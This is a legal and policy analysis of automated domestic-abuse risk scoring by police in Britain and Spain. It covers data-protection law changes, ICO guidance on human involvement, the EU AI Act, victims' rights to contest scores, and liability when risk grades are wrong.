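Until the British rules changed in February 2026, section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in the part on *Law enforcement processing* (2018), stopped police from taking a "significant decision" by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affected them. When the law did allow such a decision, section 50 gave the person a month to ask for a review and the police a month to respond, according to the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*.

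The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced both sections on 5 February 2026. It also changed the parallel rules for organisations such as councils and hospitals. The government describes the new rules as "more permissive" in *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*.

| | Police, before February 2026 | Police, now | Councils and hospitals, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Only if a law required or authorised them | Allowed, with safeguards | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
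| The same, using sensitive data | Same rule | Only with explicit consent, or if a law requires or authorises them | Only with explicit consent, or on limited contractual or legal grounds with a substantial public interest |
| Effect that counts as significant | Adverse legal effect, or any significant effect | Adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect | Legal or similarly significant effect, good or bad |

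The safeguards must let people learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The police can withhold all these safeguards where necessary, for example to prevent crime or protect someone else's rights. In that case, a person at the force must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Criminal history is not on the list of sensitive data. A police force could therefore use a model like the one from Manchester, built on past calls and charges, to lower a call's priority without anyone checking the decision, as long as the safeguards were in place. It would need authorisation in law or the explicit consent of everyone concerned to do the same with a model that used DASH answers about health. Even the relationship field might count as sensitive if it shows that two men are partners. The new rules make it easiest to automate decisions with models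 that use the least of what the victim said.

#### When is an extra review a significant decision?

West Yorkshire Police first planned to run their tool in the background alongside DASH. If the software rated a case as high risk and DASH graded it lower, a supervisor would review it again. The force asked the ICO whether sending a case for that review was itself a significant automated decision.

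The ICO said the force should ask whether a person had any meaningful part in choosing which cases got the review, and then what difference the review made. The key question was whether a case could reach an outcome, or miss one, only because the two scores disagreed. Most cases already passed through several human checks, so the ICO thought the extra check might have no significant effect. It recommended drawing a decision tree that marked every point where the software changed the process.

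Under this reasoning, which predates the new Act, the more useful a review is, the harder it is to call its effect insignificant. Suppose the rule sends 400 cases a year to a supervisor, who raises 80 of them to high risk. The software made a different outcome possible for those 80 couples. If the supervisor never changed a grade, the review would have no significant effect, but it would also be a waste of time.

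The word "adverse" in the new test also matters. A woman whose grade goes up gains protection and has little to complain about, but her partner might have a case if restrictions follow. A woman whom both methods rate too low is in the hardest position. She may suffer most from not having a review, but she will probably never know that other women had one.

#### What counts as human involvement

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance for organisations outside police data law, sets a fairly demanding standard for human involvement. The reviewer needs training, access to the relevant data and the authority to change the result, and must use that authority before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked cases. Entering data for the software to process does not count as human involvement either.

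The ICO's guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that sorts arriving patients by predicted risk. If nobody meaningfully reviews the order, the hospital is making automated decisions. A domestic abuse service that answered referrals strictly in order of risk score would be in much the same position.

The police rules use the same phrase, "meaningful human involvement", so the draft is a useful guide for forces too. Spanish and Basque officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. If a British force copied that practice, a suspect could cite the draft to argue that the decision was automated in his case, because no officer had the power to decide in his favour.

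In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, could be making an automated decision just by producing a credit score, if a lender drew strongly on it. The case did not concern police data, which a separate EU directive covers. But a lawyer for someone assessed by VioGén could argue that police also draw strongly on the software, since officers keep the risk level it assigns in about 95 per cent of cases.

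#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies in Spain but not in the United Kingdom. Sanz Gallardo writes that it classes AI used in justice and security as high-risk, which brings duties on transparency, record-keeping, human oversight and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses is narrower, because it names particular uses, but two entries cover domestic abuse scores. One covers police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and the other covers tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling.

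Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Its preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt among the characteristics on which nobody should be judged in this way. The ban does not cover tools that help a human assess someone's involvement in crime if objective, verifiable facts already link the person being assessed to criminal activity.

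A model that used address, income and marital status to identify unreported abusers would therefore probably be illegal in Spain, while one that used the same fields to identify likely victims would be legal, subject to the high-risk duties. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a prediction that a woman's partner will attack her is also a prediction about him. The police could name her as the subject of the score and then use it to restrict him. Regulators should consider how the police use the score as well as whom it names.

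The original Act applied the high-risk duties to these tools from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A buyer should check the amended text before relying on either date. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply.

It is also uncertain whether VioGén's established score legally counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their results, but not software that only follows rules written by people. VioGén adds up fixed weights, although its developers used statistics to choose some of them. If it falls outside the definition, Spain's most widely used risk score would be exempt from duties that would apply to a small pilot of a random forest.

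### Can I see the score and contest it?

People in Britain can ask a police force for the personal data it holds about them, but the force can restrict its answer, for instance to protect an investigation or another person. The ICO's *Law Enforcement* pages include guidance on when forces may do this. Since August 2025 a court has been able to inspect withheld data when someone disputes a refusal, according to VinciWorks' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act coming into force* (2025).

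These procedures are too slow for a victim in danger. A police force normally has a month to answer a request for data, but Lina was killed in Benalmádena about three weeks after her assessment. Victims in England and Wales can ask for a review when the police or prosecutors decide not to charge a suspect, but they have no comparable national right to have a risk grade reviewed. Forces could offer such a review without a new law. A victim who disagreed with her grade would ask for a second opinion, and a supervisor new to the case would speak to her within 24 hours.

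Disclosure to the suspect needs more care, because a couple's score contains information about two people. Telling him that "victim afraid of being killed" had raised the score would reveal what she had told the police. Under a workable rule, the victim would get her grade and the reasons for it. The suspect would get the grounds for any action against him and the entries from his own record. If the suspect challenged the action, a judge could see the whole file.

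#### What there is to contest

It is hard to prove that a risk score was wrong, because a 16 per cent risk can be correct even if no attack follows. The inputs are easier to challenge. A file may include a charge against another man, or list a couple as separated when they still live together. An officer may have recorded "no" when the victim said "yes", so it is important to read the answers back to her.

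Any correction to a score has to reach everyone who received the original. West Yorkshire Police plans to share scores with councils and other statutory bodies, and may share them with prosecutors and judges when someone applies for a domestic abuse protection order. The ICO told the force to limit how recipients could use the scores. It also warned that a score stored in the wrong system could become a general warning marker, which officers might see when dealing with the person about an unrelated matter.

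A judge who receives a score needs an explanation too. Valdivia and colleagues describe a Basque woman they call María, whose former husband got a low score. The judge considered the risk high because the man was stalking her and her daughter by walking around their home and buzzing the entryphone. The scale did not count this behaviour. One Basque judge told the researchers about repeatedly trying and failing to find out what a score was based on. A defence lawyer could still tell the court that the police considered the risk low. Some investigating judges have only an hour to decide on protection, which leaves little time to question a score.

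#### What a public register can answer

British central government departments must publish a standard record of each algorithm they use, and other public bodies, including police forces, may do so. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police first published one for DARAT in October 2022, while the tool was still in development. Its summary gives the tool's purpose, its two planned uses and an email address for the development team.

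This is more than most forces offer, and it lets researchers and journalists ask informed questions. But a victim wants to know whether the police scored her, what the result was, which facts counted most and whom to call if they are wrong. She will not get an answer that night by emailing the developers. In the EU, the AI Act's database will list high-risk police tools only in a section closed to the public, so even the general description may be missing.

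West Yorkshire Police and the ICO discussed what to tell different audiences about the force's tool, including a broad explanation that it is designed to be more accurate than DASH. They agreed that the force did not have to give every audience the technical details. The ICO saw value in publishing the results of fairness tests, which would be much more informative than a statement of aims. The usual argument for secrecy, that disclosure would help people manipulate the score, is also weak here. The participants thought an abuser was unlikely to be able to do this because the score depends on crimes already on file, though the force decided to check with a focus group.

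#### What survivors and their advocates ask for

Aislinn Conrad, a former social worker at the University of Iowa, has proposed a framework for social agencies that use AI in cases of child abuse, partner violence and elder abuse. According to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026), Conrad wants families and survivors to have a real say in how agencies use these systems, to understand why an algorithm flagged them and to be able to contest the decision. Under the framework, agencies would audit a system for fairness before using it and regularly afterwards, and would use it to find people who need housing, childcare or other services, not to watch them more closely.

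Conrad would let people contest a flag even if a social worker had approved it. This goes further than British law, whose new data-protection safeguards apply only when no person has been meaningfully involved in the decision. Conrad's approach is the right starting point for most real systems, because few agencies acknowledge letting software decide alone.

The framework is harder to apply when one member of the family is the abuser. An agency that explained a flag to the family as a whole could reveal to a violent man that his partner had spoken to a social worker. It would need to give family members separate explanations and do so safely. The recommendations have not been tested in a trial, so nobody knows yet whether agencies that adopt them make better decisions.

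Groups that support migrant women in Britain want police to stop passing victims' details to the immigration authorities. Southall Black Sisters, a charity for Black and minority women, and the campaign group Liberty made a formal complaint about the practice in 2018. In 2020 official reviewers recommended that officers stop sharing details when their only concern was a victim's immigration status, but the government rejected a complete ban in 2021. A model that combines nationality, address and the need for an interpreter would make such sharing easier. A force that wants migrant women to report abuse should promise in writing that the data will not leave the protection system for immigration purposes.

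### Who pays if the grade was wrong?

European human-rights law requires the police to assess risk properly, whatever tool they use. The main case is *Kurt v. Austria*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021. In 2012 a woman told Austrian police that her husband had raped, choked and threatened her. The police ordered him to stay away from the family home and her parents' home. Three days after her report, he went to their son's school and shot the boy dead.

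The court held that authorities must respond at once to allegations of domestic violence and carry out an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" risk assessment. They may not rely only on the victim's view of the danger, and they must consider the children separately. If they find a real and immediate risk to someone's life, they must take suitable preventive steps. The judges thought well-researched checklists could help and that victims should learn the result of the assessment. The court found by ten votes to seven that Austria had done enough, because the police could not have foreseen, from what they knew, an attack at the school.

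A model built only on police history would not meet this standard by itself. It has no information about what the woman said that evening, and it may leave out the children. A low score is therefore a poor defence if the interview recorded a credible death threat.

A high score can create liability for the police, because their duty to act covers risks that they knew about or ought to have known about. If a model rates a woman's risk of attack at 30 per cent and nobody contacts her before she is attacked, her family can use the log to show what the force knew. No fixed percentage makes a risk "real and immediate", and most women with that score would not be attacked. But a force that lacks the staff to respond should at least record why it put other cases first.

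#### Claims in Britain

Families in England and Wales usually find it easier to sue under the Human Rights Act than for negligence. In 2009 Joanna Michael called 999 to report that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. One force marked the call for an immediate response, but the neighbouring force that had to attend gave it a lower priority, and her former partner killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the police owed her no duty of care in negligence, but it allowed her family's human-rights claim to go to trial.

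A score that lowered the priority of a call could lead to the same kind of case. The family would normally have a year to start it. Someone harmed by discrimination or the misuse of data can bring a separate claim for compensation, but they first have to know about the score.

#### Claims in Spain

Under Spanish law, people harmed by a public service can claim compensation from the public administration without proving that a particular official was at fault. After paying, the administration must try to recover the money from any official who acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

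In 2020 Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to compensate the family of a woman whose husband had killed her in 2016. She had reported him, but VioGén had rated her risk as not appreciable. The Supreme Court had already awarded €600,000 in 2018 to Ángela González Carreño, whose former husband killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit in 2003. That killing happened before VioGén existed, which shows that protection can fail for reasons other than a wrong risk score.

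The Spanish arrangement is fairer to officers than one that makes a family find someone to blame. An officer who recorded sound reasons keeps their job, and the family can still claim compensation. The money also comes from the body that can change the thresholds.

### Who answers for what

| Who | What they answer for | What they should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The outcome, the inputs, the error rates and the known limits | Test results by group, and access for independent auditors |
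| Police force | The decision to use the model, checks for bias, training, and what each score leads to | Equality and data-protection assessments, and regular monitoring results |
| Officer | The interview, the accuracy of the answers, and the final grade | A log entry with reasons, made at the time |
| Ministry | National forms, weights, thresholds and review intervals, and the money for protection | Published tests of the system, and data for outside audits |

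A police force that buys a model from a company keeps its legal duties, so it has to obtain what it needs to meet them through the contract. After *Bridges*, a force should refuse to buy from a supplier that will not allow testing for bias. The contract should also say who pays for retraining, and who compensates victims if the supplier concealed a known fault.

A police force's data-protection assessment should focus on the risks to the people the force scores. When the Information Commissioner's Office reviewed West Yorkshire Police's assessment, it found that the force had rated risks mainly by their effect on budgets, performance and reputation, and had written little about harm to individuals. The force then rewrote the ratings around physical, emotional and material harm.

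A ministry that designs the system, as in Spain, takes on the developer's duties as well as its own. At least one other body should be able to examine the results.

A victim should not have to work out which of these four made the mistake. She should be able to complain to the police force that graded her risk. The force should first make sure she is safe, then find out whether the fault lay in the interview, the records or the model.
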